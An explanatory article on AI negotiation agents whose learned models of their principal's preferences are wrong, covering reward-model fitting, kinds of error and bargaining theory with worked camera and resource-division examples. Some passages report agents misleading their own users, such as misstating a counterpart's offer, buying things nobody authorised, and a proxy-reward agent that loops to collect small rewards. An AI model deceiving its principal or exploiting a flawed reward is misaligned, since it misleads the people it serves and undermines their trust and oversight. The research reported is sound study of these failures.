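# How AI negotiation agents perform when their learned reward models are wrong

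## What a negotiation agent learns, and how it can be wrong

An AI negotiation agent is a program that bargains for someone else. It makes offers, reads the replies and, if its instructions allow, closes the deal. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the party on the other side, human or machine, is the counterpart. Computer scientists have built such programs since at least the 1990s, mostly for two programs to exchange structured bids. With large language models, agents can now also haggle in ordinary prose over cars, used goods and supply contracts.

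An agent can serve its principal only as well as it represents what the principal wants, and it nearly always has to learn that. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on AI agents in markets, argues that people will want agents that are capable, faithful and knowledgeable about their preferences. A capable and faithful agent can still bargain hard for the wrong outcome if it misunderstands those preferences.

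### From interview to deal

Suppose a buyer wants a DSLR camera and leaves the purchase to an agent. The buyer would pay up to $500, the camera costs the seller $400, and the seller asks $550. These prices come from *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025).

The agent starts by interviewing the buyer. In *Project Deal*, a trial marketplace for staff at the AI developer Anthropic, a similar interview was used to write a custom system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model reads before anything else. In the camera example, the buyer gives a product, a ceiling price and perhaps a remark about delivery or a warranty. From this the agent has to work out the buyer's utility function, a rule that gives each possible deal a number for how much the buyer values it. A common form is a weighted sum, which multiplies the score for each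 issue in the contract by that issue's importance and adds the results. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a simulated car purchase with ten contract terms.

The buyer's $500 is a reservation value, the worst terms a party should accept rather than walk away. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) defines it as the utility a negotiator receives if there is no agreement, which is equivalent when price is the only issue. The seller's reservation value is $400, so both sides can accept any price in between. If the buyer's true limit were $390, no price would be acceptable to both, and the negotiation should end without a deal, which is called an impasse.

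The two sides then take turns making an offer, accepting the last one or walking away. Neither reveals its utility function because, as *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* shows, a party can do better by understating what the deal is worth to it when a rule divides the gains according to what the parties declare. So the buyer's agent has to guess the seller's cost from the seller's offers.

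If they sign at $450, each side gains $50 over having no deal. This is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two gains (here 50 × 50 = 2,500). The deal is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can improve it for one party without harming the other. When price is the only issue, Pareto efficiency is a weak test, because every price between $400 and $500 passes it.

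Adding a second issue lets the Pareto test rule out more deals. Suppose the seller can add a warranty that costs it $15 and is worth $40 to the buyer. Selling the camera with the warranty for $477.50 gives each side a gain of $62.50, so the $450 deal without it is no longer Pareto-efficient. Such trades exist when the parties value issues differently, as *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) explains. The buyer's agent will find this one only if its model of the buyer's preferences includes the warranty.

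### Fitting a reward model to choices

Few buyers can state the weights in their own utility function. Most can say which of two deals they would rather have, so developers collect such choices and fit a function that would make those choices likely. The product is a reward model, a learned estimate of a utility function. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

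P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which rises towards 100% as A's score increases relative to the other option's. Economists call this the binary logit model of choice, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, and fit it the same way, by choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable.

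Oh and colleagues fitted a score for price negotiations to people's judgments. They showed twenty online workers twenty pairs of negotiations and asked which of each pair was better for the buyer. The score combines three measures. Consumer surplus is the share of the range between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit that the buyer keeps. Negotiation power is how far the price fell from the asking price towards the cost. The acquisition ratio is how closely the product bought resembles the product wanted. The fitted weights, rescaled to add up to 3, were 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10 respectively.

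In one pair of dialogues, the same camera sold for $450 in one and $500 in the other. At $450 the surplus is 0.5 and the negotiation power is 0.67; at $500 they are 0 and 0.33. The product match is 1 in both. The weighted scores are 2.20 and 1.40, and from the difference of 0.80 the formula gives a 69% chance that a person picks the cheaper purchase. This looks low for the same camera at $50 less. The rescaling may be part of the reason, since multiplying all the weights by the same number keeps the order of the deals but changes the probabilities.

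*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, warns that a reward model is a proxy and not an absolute measurement, because only differences in score enter the formula. Adding 10 to every deal's score changes none of the predicted choices. Comparisons between deals therefore can't establish the reservation value, which is how good a deal must be to beat no deal, unless some of the pairs include walking away as an option. In the camera example, Oh and colleagues count an impasse as 0, and their formula gives the right camera at the full $550 a score of at least 0.6, although that price is $50 over the buyer's limit. The agent must rely on the spending limit in its scenario prompt to reject that deal.

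The model also assumes that one consistent score explains all the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways people break this assumption. They can prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, and their preferences differ from one another's. The same paper cites a result that pairwise choices cannot reveal which types of people are in a mixed group, and that people have to rank three or more options to reveal this. A reward model that pools the choices of twenty strangers therefore describes a blend of their preferences, which may not match the camera buyer's.

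An agent can also estimate its user's preferences from a ranking. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) describes an agent that receives a partial ranking of possible bids from its user and searches for a utility function that orders those bids in nearly the same way. The resulting function is least reliable for bids the user never ranked.

### The principal model, the training reward and the counterpart model

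The principal model is the agent's estimate of its own principal's utility function. It can be a fitted function, but in language-model agents it is often just text in a prompt. Oh and colleagues combine the two by writing their fitted formula into the buyer agent's prompt. Shahidi and colleagues attribute errors in this model to principals who cannot fully articulate what they want and to agents that misread what principals do say. They expect better AI to reduce the misreading, but they expect principals to still have much of their difficulty articulating what they want. Even a short interview gives the agent some information. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a book exchange, agents matched their person's ranking on 61% of pairs after a five-minute chat, compared with about 50% for guessing.

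The principal, the user whom the agent represents, is the natural person to notice an error in what the agent has learned, but usually sees too little of the negotiation to do so. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations, some with a user who could talk to the agent but could not see the agents' messages to each other. In 14.3% of the negotiations with a user, agents misled or unduly pressured the user they represented, for instance by reporting a $52 offer when the real one was $48. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models often cannot tell when a user's stated preferences settle a choice and when they leave it open. An agent built on such a model may buy something that nobody authorised and report it as the user's wish.

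The training reward is the score that shaped the agent's behaviour during reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program towards actions that score well. The 2017 paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes training one neural network to predict which behaviour people prefer, and another, the policy, to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can. If training pushes a learned reward so far that the true value behind it falls, researchers call this overoptimisation. The policy does the bargaining and no longer needs the reward network, but any mistake in the reward may survive in the policy's weights. If training rewarded agreement too heavily, the agent may concede too early for every principal it serves, whatever the prompt. Someone buying a single camera has almost no chance of spotting this, but the developer can detect it by running the agent through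 many negotiations in which the right utility function is known.

The counterpart model is the agent's estimate of what the other side wants and will accept. It can be a fitted function that the agent updates after each bid, or a line in a language model's private reasoning. In one exchange from Oh and colleagues, the buyer's agent assumed the seller's cost was $300, then raised its estimate to $350 when the seller came down by only $50. If the agent's estimate is too low, the seller rejects its offers and the agent can revise, but if the estimate is too high, the seller accepts and the agent never learns that it overpaid.

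An error in one of these models can cause an error in another. Both price terms in Oh and colleagues' score depend on the seller's cost, which the buyer's agent does not know. Buying the camera for $450 scores 2.20 with the true cost of $400, but 1.71 with an assumed cost of $300. Oh and colleagues prompt the agent to assume the lowest realistic cost. This is a reasonable way to make it bargain harder, but if the assumed cost is wrong, the agent also misjudges how well the buyer is doing.

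### Kinds of error

Misspecification is a mismatch between a model and what it models, including wrong assumptions that more data would not correct. The mildest mismatch is noise, which arises when people choose inconsistently. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) explains that random utility theory allows for this by splitting utility into a systematic part and an error term. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for such noise, and if the noise has no pattern, it averages out over more comparisons.

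Errors are harder to correct when the model includes the right issues but gives them the wrong weights. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes some of these errors to labels that record which option won but not which attribute decided it, so the fitting procedure has to infer the reason from patterns across similar examples. Even a small error in a weight can change the agent's choice. The seller in the camera example also stocks a simpler digital camera, which at $350 would score 2.16 against 2.20 for the DSLR at $450. If the weight on product match were 0.93 instead of 1.10, the simpler camera would score higher and the agent would choose the wrong one.

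Sometimes the model has no term for an issue. An agent that ignores the warranty treats the $477.50 offer as $27.50 worse than the bare camera and turns down a trade that would help both sides. Oh and colleagues found that a score based on profit alone predicted their participants' choices with an accuracy of 0.68, against 0.80 for the full score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With twenty participants, the size of that gap is uncertain, but its direction is plausible because people often pay more to get the product they came for. More data of the same sort will not add the missing term. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (2014) suggests having the agent return a shortlist, so that the user can choose from it using preferences that were never written down.

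If an agent's reservation value is too strict, the agent rejects deals its principal would have welcomed. *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) notes that ambitious reservation values within a negotiating team can rule out every possible offer before talks begin. If the reservation value is too loose, say $550 for the camera buyer, the agent can pay the asking price and leave the buyer $50 worse off than if they had bought no camera.

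The agent can also misjudge its principal's attitude to delay or risk. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a home seller who wants both a high price and a quick sale. The agent must know how much of one the seller would give up for the other. If the seller would happily wait a month for another $10,000 but the agent treats a month's delay as costing $15,000, the agent will accept today's lower bid. This error is probably the default when the interview doesn't cover patience. Reusens and colleagues cite studies in which language models discounted the future more steeply than people do and differed from one another in risk aversion.

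### A wrong model or poor bargaining

An agent can reach a bad deal without having misunderstood anyone. Cosentino and colleagues gave agents their own utility weights and, in some conditions, a ranked summary of what the other side cared about. The agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately in their written reasoning, but this did little to improve their results. When only the seller had the information, the buyer's utility rose and the seller's fell, because sellers used the information to accommodate buyers. Final terms followed the first price offered much more closely than they followed the agents' utility weights. Requiring agents to state a concession and a demand before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient.

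Pan and colleagues' results also support this. Agents that had to ask a simulated user for the preferences earned 13.7% more on average than agents whose prompt contained them exactly. The agents with the exact preferences could therefore have earned more, and a lack of information about the principal's preferences cannot explain the shortfall. The advantage came from haggling over terms such as price, and it disappeared in the two games about dividing a stock of goods. Principals may also miss this kind of loss. Staff whose Project Deal agent ran on a weaker model got worse prices and did not seem to notice, according to Anthropic's account in Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold*.

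Researchers can cleanly separate the effects of limited negotiating skill from those of reward error by running the same agent with the true utility function and again with the learned one. With the true function, any shortfall from the best attainable deal is due to limited skill. Any further shortfall with the learned function is due to reward error. Few studies run both, so a low score in a negotiation benchmark is weak evidence of reward error.

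### Measuring robustness

An agent is robust to a wrong reward model if its deals still score well under the correct one. The first measure is therefore the principal's true utility, which can't be calculated from the learned reward. True utility is easy to measure in simulations because the experimenter writes the utility function. Cosentino and colleagues scale it from 0 at the walk-away point to 1 at the agent's ideal contract.

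An average can hide how an agent fails, so impasses and harmful deals (deals that leave the principal worse off than no deal) need to be counted separately. Oh and colleagues count each impasse as a 0 in the average, so an agent that always closes mediocre deals can tie with one that closes excellent deals half the time. Harmful deals can hardly occur in the car-purchase study because it sets each side's reservation value at the worst feasible contract, which makes almost any agreement better than walking away.

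The last measure is the joint gain, the sum of what both sides gain over having no deal. It separates value that the agent gives to the counterpart from value that it destroys. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes this distinction for procurement, where an agent can destroy value by delaying or by accepting terms worse than no deal. In the camera example without a warranty, a buyer's agent with too loose a limit might pay $490 when $450 was available. The buyer loses $40, the seller gains $40, and the joint gain stays at $100. An agent that overlooks the warranty and settles at $450 costs its buyer only $12.50, but the seller also loses $12.50, so the joint gain drops from $125 to $100.

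## Theory: how a fixed error changes the deal

Simple bargaining rules make it possible to calculate exactly how much a principal loses when its agent has the wrong model of it. The easiest case is a fixed error, where the agent starts with a mistaken model and learns nothing during the talks that would correct it. The bargaining rule picks a deal using the utility function the agent declares, but the deal's value to the principal depends on the principal's true utility function.

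Economists have studied this gap since the 1970s, mostly for people who misstate their preferences on purpose. Their theorems also apply to an agent that misstates its principal's preferences by mistake, because a given declaration leads to the same deal whatever the reason for it. The theorems do not, however, measure reward error in AI agents.

### An error about price

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. The buyer's agent declares the value in its model, and the seller declares its true cost. If the declared value is higher than the cost, they trade at a price halfway between the two. Otherwise, they don't trade. Whatever the agent declared, the buyer's real gain from a deal is 100 minus the price.

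An agent with the correct model trades when the cost is below 100, which happens in half of all negotiations. The buyer gains 12.5 on average from each deal, so its expected gain per negotiation is 6.25. The seller's expected gain is the same, so the joint expected gain is 12.5 per negotiation.

If the agent's model instead puts the value at 120, the agent pays 10 more in the deals it would have made anyway. Those deals occur in half of all negotiations, so the buyer loses an average of 5 per negotiation. The agent also makes new deals with sellers whose costs are between 100 and 120. These occur in a fifth of negotiations at an average price of 115, so the buyer loses an average of 15 per deal, or another 3 per negotiation. The expected gain is 6.25 − 5 − 3 = −1.75, and the buyer would be better off without an agent. The price exceeds 100 whenever the seller's cost is above 80, so four in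 seven of this agent's deals lose the buyer money.

If the model puts the value at 80 instead, the buyer does better than with the correct model. The agent pays 10 less when the seller's cost is below 80, which happens in 30% of negotiations, so the buyer gains 3 more on average. The agent loses the deals with sellers whose costs are between 80 and 100. These make up 20% of negotiations and would have gained the buyer 5 on average, so the loss is 1. The expected gain is 6.25 + 3 − 1 = 8.25. None of the deals is harmful, but the share of negotiations that end in an impasse rises from 50% to 70%.

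An agent that overstates the goods' value to the buyer sometimes buys goods that cost the seller more than they are worth to the buyer, while an agent that understates it misses trades that would have created value. Either error wastes an average of 10 in a fifth of negotiations, which lowers the average joint gain from 12.5 to 10.5. The seller gains 12.25 on average when the agent overstates the value and 2.25 when it understates it.

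For an error e, positive when the model overstates the value, these effects combine into one formula, which holds for errors of up to 50 in either direction:

Buyer's expected gain = 6.25 − 0.25e − 0.0075e²

The middle term is the effect on price, which hurts the buyer when e is positive and helps when it is negative. The last term is the effect of changing which deals the agent makes, and it hurts the buyer whether e is positive or negative. The best error is an understatement of 16.7, which gives the buyer 8.33, and any understatement smaller than 33.3 gives the buyer more than the correct model does. An overstatement of 16.7 eliminates the buyer's entire gain.

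Errors reduce the buyer's expected gain even when they average zero. If the agent's model is 20 too high half the time and 20 too low the other half, the buyer's expected gain is 3.25, about half of what it would be with a correct model. Under this rule, being cautious about the principal's limit helps. A developer who knew the size of these errors but not their direction could subtract 16.7 from every modelled value, which would raise the buyer's expected gain to 5.33.

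### When the seller shades too

The low declaration is profitable only because the seller answers it with its true cost. A real seller would have reason to ask for more than its cost, which economists call shading. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed a game in which both sides can shade their offers. Each submits a sealed offer without knowing the other's reservation value, and the two offers determine whether they trade and at what price.

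Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, give the equilibrium when the price is the average of the two offers and both parties' values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. If that range is 50 to 150, as in the example, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 41.7 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 25, so they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. A buyer who values the good at 100 offers 91.7. A seller with a cost of 60 asks for 81.7, and they trade at 86.7. A seller with a cost of 80 asks for 95, so there is no deal, although a trade would have created a gain of 20.

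The same three principal models perform very differently against a seller who shades this way. The table shows the buyer's expected gain when the true value is 100.

| | Model says 80 | Model says 100 | Model says 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller declares its true cost, agent declares its modelled value | 8.25 | 6.25 | −1.75 |
| Seller shades, agent offers its full modelled value | 1.59 | 2.34 | −5.91 |
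| Seller shades, agent shades from its modelled value | 1.13 | 3.13 | 1.13 |

In the second row, understating the value no longer helps, though overstating it is still much worse. An agent that offers 80 reaches a deal only with sellers whose costs are below 57.5, and the lower price doesn't make up for the lost trades.

The asymmetry disappears in the third row, where an error of 20 costs the buyer 2 in either direction. An agent that shades correctly is already making its best offer, so an accidental understatement makes the offer too low. Understatement helped in the first row because that agent would otherwise have revealed the buyer's true limit. Developers who can teach an agent to shade should therefore aim for an accurate principal model and build the caution into the bargaining strategy.

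Shading by both sides reduces the joint gain even when both models are perfect. Averaged over all possible values and costs, efficient trade would create a joint gain of 16.7, but the equilibrium delivers 14.1. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules lead to trade in exactly the cases where the value exceeds the cost, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. Their theorem covers a risk-neutral buyer and seller who each know only their own value or cost, draw it independently from overlapping continuous ranges, and may refuse to take part. In this example the subsidy would have to average at least 16.7, as much as the trade would create. They also showed that, without a subsidy, no other rules would give a higher expected joint gain than the 14.1 here.

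Their proof uses the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a broker could ask both parties for their values, do the shading for them and reach the same outcome. Each party would then do best by reporting honestly. An agent on a platform with such a broker would report its modelled value. The third row of the table would then apply, so an error in either direction would hurt the agent's principal.

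The theorem has exceptions. In one example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and the two can trade efficiently at a fixed price of 2. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a trader's wealth does not affect how much the good is worth to them, and find that efficient trade is possible if utility does not respond too strongly to private information. Ordinary haggling over price can still be expected to produce some impasses between well-informed agents, so a high impasse rate does not by itself show that an agent misunderstood its principal.

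### An error about which issue matters

When a deal covers two issues, a wrong model can hurt both sides without any dispute about price. Suppose two firms have to divide the hours on a shared machine and the floor space in a shared storeroom. The principal's utility is 0.7 times its share of the hours plus 0.3 times its share of the space. The counterpart's weights are 0.4 for hours and 0.6 for space. Both get zero if there is no deal. The two agents agree on the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

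With a correct model, the principal gets all the hours and the counterpart gets all the space. Their utilities are 0.70 and 0.60, and the product is 0.42. Moving a tenth of the space to the principal would change the utilities to 0.73 and 0.54 and lower the product to 0.39.

Suppose the agent swaps the principal's weights, putting 0.3 on hours and 0.7 on space. The product of the declared gains is now largest when the principal gets five sixths of the space and the counterpart gets the rest of the space and all the hours. This deal is worth 0.7 × 5/6 = 0.58 under the agent's model, but its true value to the principal is 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.25. The counterpart gets 0.50, less than the 0.60 it would have had against a correct agent. Splitting both the hours and the space in half without negotiating would have given each firm 0.50, which is better for the principal and no worse for the counterpart.

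Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, notes that the Nash solution gives each party at least half of the utility it would have from receiving everything. This guarantee does not protect the principal here because it applies to declared utility. The agent's declared utility of 0.58 satisfies it, but the principal's true utility is only a quarter of the maximum.

A smaller error in the weights may do no damage. The next table shows what happens as the modelled weight on hours falls from its true value of 0.7 and the weight on space rises by the same amount.

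| Modelled weight on hours | Principal receives | Principal's true utility | Counterpart's utility | Agent's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | all the hours | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | all the hours | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.41 | all the hours, 15% of the space | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.39 | 83% of the space | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 83% of the space | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

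The deal does not change until the weight falls below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.4, the principal gains from the error, because its agent claims to care more about space and gets some of it in addition to all the hours. The principal's true utility then drops from 0.75 just above 0.4 to 0.25 just below it.

The threshold is the counterpart's own weight on hours, because the Nash solution gives each issue first to the party that puts relatively more weight on it. At exactly 0.4 the two declared utility functions are identical. Every division worth 0.50 to each side then gives the same product of declared utilities, but the true value of these divisions to the principal ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The counterpart's behaviour would not reveal the fall, and neither would the agent's own estimate, which rises as its model gets worse. Both firms' declared utilities stay close to 0.50 on either side of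 the threshold.

The drop is sudden because the utilities are weighted sums. If each extra hour were worth less than the one before, the division would shift gradually. All-or-nothing contract terms would make it jump again, much as a small error in one weight made the camera buyer's agent choose the wrong camera.

This kind of threshold protects the principal against small errors, but not every agent has one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a single agent, with no bargaining, that can either head for its real goal or stay at an intermediate state on the way. The goal has a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to a long wait elsewhere. If the learned reward is correct everywhere except that it gives M/20 for staying at the intermediate state, the agent stays there for good, because it collects the small reward repeatedly. In a negotiation, a training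 reward that gave a little for every round in which the counterpart kept talking could have the same effect. A small error cannot build up this way when the hours and space are divided only once.

### Why a wrong model can help its principal

The understated price and the weight of 0.41 both left the principal better off than the correct values would have. Research on strategic misstatement explains when this happens. In the simplest case, the parties divide a sum of money and can misstate only their attitudes to risk. Economists represent risk aversion by a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the last.

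Suppose two parties divide $100 by the Nash solution. If both declare that every dollar is worth the same to them, each gets $50. If one declares a utility equal to the square root of the money, that party gets $33 and the other gets $67. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved more generally in 1981 that a bargainer does better when its opponent is replaced by one with the same preferences but a more concave utility function, as *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) recounts. The new opponent is more risk-averse and settles for less, because the first dollars matter most to it and it gains relatively little from holding out for more.

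*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows that if the parties may declare any concave utility function, each does best to declare a linear one, whatever the other declares. So both declare linear functions, and they split the money equally. An agent that has wrongly learned that a cautious principal is indifferent to risk is therefore making the best possible declaration. In the example, it earns the principal $50 instead of $33.

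Gómez dropped the restriction to concave functions, since someone willing to misstate their preferences has little reason to stop at risk neutrality. No single declaration is then best against every opponent. In his example, a more cautious and a less cautious party divide two goods. The cautious party gets a third of everything if both declare truthfully, and half if both make straight-line declarations. When the parties can also pretend to like risk, the cautious party can get any share from a quarter to a half, and the party that commits to its declaration first has the advantage. In his model, parties whose claims are too greedy to be compatible toss a coin for all the goods.

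The advantage of seeming bold also depends on the deal being riskless. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a party worse off than no deal, such as buying a used machine that may be broken. A more risk-averse party then needs better terms before it will agree, and the Nash solution gives it those terms. An agent that ignores its principal's caution would accept worse terms than it should. Osborne studied a bargaining game in which the parties do not know each other's attitude to risk, and found that a party may want to appear more risk-averse than it is.

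Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, question the original result more deeply, finding it odd that attitudes to risk should affect how a riskless sum of money is divided. In an alternative theory of choice, which separates attitudes to risk from the value of money, changes in risk aversion don't affect the division between two risk-averse bargainers. Between two risk-loving bargainers, the one who becomes more risk-loving gets less. Whether it helps an agent to err towards more or less risk aversion therefore depends on the kind of deal, what the parties know and which theory of choice describes them, so designing an agent around such an error would be unwise.

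When the parties can also misstate which goods they prefer, more than one division can result. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) let both parties declare a utility function and a tie-breaking rule. He showed that the equilibrium outcomes include every division that a competitive market could reach if both parties started with half of everything and traded on their true preferences. For the machine and the storeroom, these divisions range from 0.75 for the principal and 0.50 for the counterpart to 0.50 for the principal and 0.71 for the counterpart. All are Pareto-efficient, and the truthful result of 0.70 and 0.60 lies between the two extremes.

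This outcome is surprisingly good for two parties who both misstate what they want. They reach it by declaring the same weights, which makes many divisions tie, and by choosing tie-breaking rules that pick a good one. An agent that has merely learned the wrong weights has no such rule. Kıbrıs warns that manipulated declarations can lead to outcomes that are not Pareto-efficient, and the swapped weights in the example produced such an outcome by accident.

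In AI delegation, the principal may also mislead the agent deliberately. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each report their parameters to a learning agent, which then plays a game repeatedly on their behalf. The agents minimise regret, meaning that over many rounds they do about as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. They react to each other's play without trying to influence it, but a user can influence how the other agents play by giving their own agent false information.

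One example is a market with two firms that choose how much to produce. Production costs each firm 1/2 per unit, and each earns 1/36 if both report their costs honestly to their agents. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, the agent produces more than it should. The rival's agent responds by producing less, so the first firm's profit rises to 1/32 while the rival's falls to 1/64. When both firms misreport, they settle on a reported cost of 2/5, both agents overproduce, and each firm earns only 1/50, less than if both had been honest.

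In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, however, mutual misreporting moves the agents to an outcome that both users prefer to the honest equilibrium. Whether biased agents destroy value therefore depends on the game, and one principal's gain from a biased agent in a test against honest counterparts is weak evidence of what would happen in a market full of similar agents. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) describes a similar trade-off in bargaining over a fixed sum, where a tougher party wins a larger share but more toughness always raises the risk that the talks break down.

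A deliberate misstatement also has an advantage over an error, because the party making it still knows the truth. In the price example, suppose the agent declares 80 but knows that the good is worth 100. If the seller's cost turns out to be 90, the agent can reopen the talks and declare 100. The option to reopen raises the buyer's expected gain from 8.25 to 9.25 if the seller takes each declaration at face value. An agent that believes the value is 80 would not reopen the talks, because it would expect to lose money on any price the seller could accept. Sellers who expected a second round would probably hold out for it, so the extra gain may not last. Even so, an agent that knows the true limit can always stop bluffing when continuing would lose it money.

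### Issues the model leaves out

The errors so far concerned issues that the agent knew about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when the agent's objective has no term for something the principal values. Its model has a single agent and no counterpart. The state of the world has L attributes, and the principal's utility rises with each of them. The agent maximises a proxy utility function that also rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Raising any attribute uses some of a limited resource, so the agent has to make trade-offs. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

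Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation converges, it converges to a point where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards its score, so it would not yet have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this is not necessarily bad for the principal, since gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. In their example of the danger, the designer of a content recommender cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so an even spread gives 5 of each and a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement and the agent reduces the other two to zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, but the total falls to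 14.1.

The second theorem shows that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the principal's utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, any change pursued far enough in one direction must become infeasible or unacceptable to the principal, which is typical when each attribute gives diminishing returns or gets harder to raise. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result holds for any optimisation method, so a better algorithm would not help.

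In a negotiation, the counterpart's walk-away point can act as the resource limit. If the agent pushes for more on one issue without conceding on another, the counterpart will leave. If the counterpart values every issue, the first theorem applies and the agent will trade away whatever its model omits. The second theorem applies less often because most issues have a natural floor. A seller can't offer less than no warranty, for example. When both parties' utilities are weighted sums, as in many negotiation studies, the second theorem's first condition also fails because returns never diminish. A liability clause fits the theorem more closely, since an agent whose model omits liability might accept almost unlimited exposure in return for a small discount.

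An omission can do more damage in a negotiation than it would to an agent acting alone, because the counterpart can take the omitted issue for nothing, but the damage depends on whether the principal should have won that issue. In the example of the machine and the storeroom, if the agent's model leaves out floor space, the principal still gets all the hours and a utility of 0.70. The counterpart takes the space, as it would have done against a correct agent, and having the space makes it willing to give up the hours. If the model leaves out hours, the principal gets five sixths of the space and a utility of only 0.25. The agent, which now puts all its weight on space, rates this deal at 0.83, higher than a correct agent would rate the best deal available.

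In the camera example, the warranty costs the seller $15 and is worth $40 to the buyer. Suppose the seller's usual offer includes the warranty, but the buyer's agent has no term for it and values the camera at $500 either way. The seller's cost is $415 with the warranty and $400 without it, so splitting the difference gives a price of $457.50 with the warranty and $450 without it. The agent agrees to drop the warranty because it counts the $7.50 discount but not the lost warranty. The buyer therefore receives $7.50 for giving up a warranty worth $40.

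The seller can drop the warranty without lowering the price only if it can hide the saving. If it drops the warranty and still claims a cost of $415, the price stays at $457.50 and the buyer gains $42.50, which is $7.50 less than if the seller had disclosed the saving. That $7.50 goes to the seller, so the concealment doesn't reduce their combined gain beyond what omitting the warranty already did.

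An agent choosing from a price list would also have dropped the warranty for any discount, however small, so the main damage from the omission doesn't require a strategic counterpart. A counterpart can even protect the principal. If the seller prefers sturdy packaging because returns are expensive, the camera will arrive in sturdy packaging although the buyer's agent never asked for it. A counterpart makes the damage worse when the two sides want opposite things on the missing issue, the principal should have won that issue, and the counterpart can hide what the concession is worth.

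Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the agent from changing any attribute its objective leaves out. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the listed attributes correctly. In a negotiation, this would mean keeping standard terms for everything the principal hasn't mentioned. If the camera's standard terms include the warranty, the agent negotiates only the price and pays $457.50, and the buyer gains $82.50. That is $20 more than the $62.50 a correct agent would get, because this agent understates what the camera is worth to the buyer and the seller believes it. If the standard terms don't include a warranty, the rule keeps the agent from finding the trade that would have added one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

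The other remedy is for the principal to update the proxy as the situation changes, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement over small steps if the agent never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something in return. Without that assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the agent off at once. If the principal combines both remedies and each time lets the agent trade only the most important attribute against the least important, the process converges on the best feasible outcome. The guarantee for updating the proxy holds only if the agent acts slowly enough for the principal to respond, so it doesn't cover an agent that signs a contract before the principal has seen a draft.

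## Theory: why errors survive learning, and how two wrong models interact

The errors in the last section stayed constant, but a real agent could keep watching its principal and update its model. More data still doesn't remove an error if the wrong utility function predicts the same behaviour as the right one, or if the agent is wrong about how its principal turns preferences into choices.

### Many utility functions fit the same behaviour

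Suppose an agent studies its principal's past negotiations and finds that the principal usually settled early, at a modest price. The principal may dislike waiting, may be patient but haggle badly, or may value the supplier's goodwill more than a slightly better price. Each explanation fits the records but implies a different utility function, so the agent cannot tell from the records what the principal wants.

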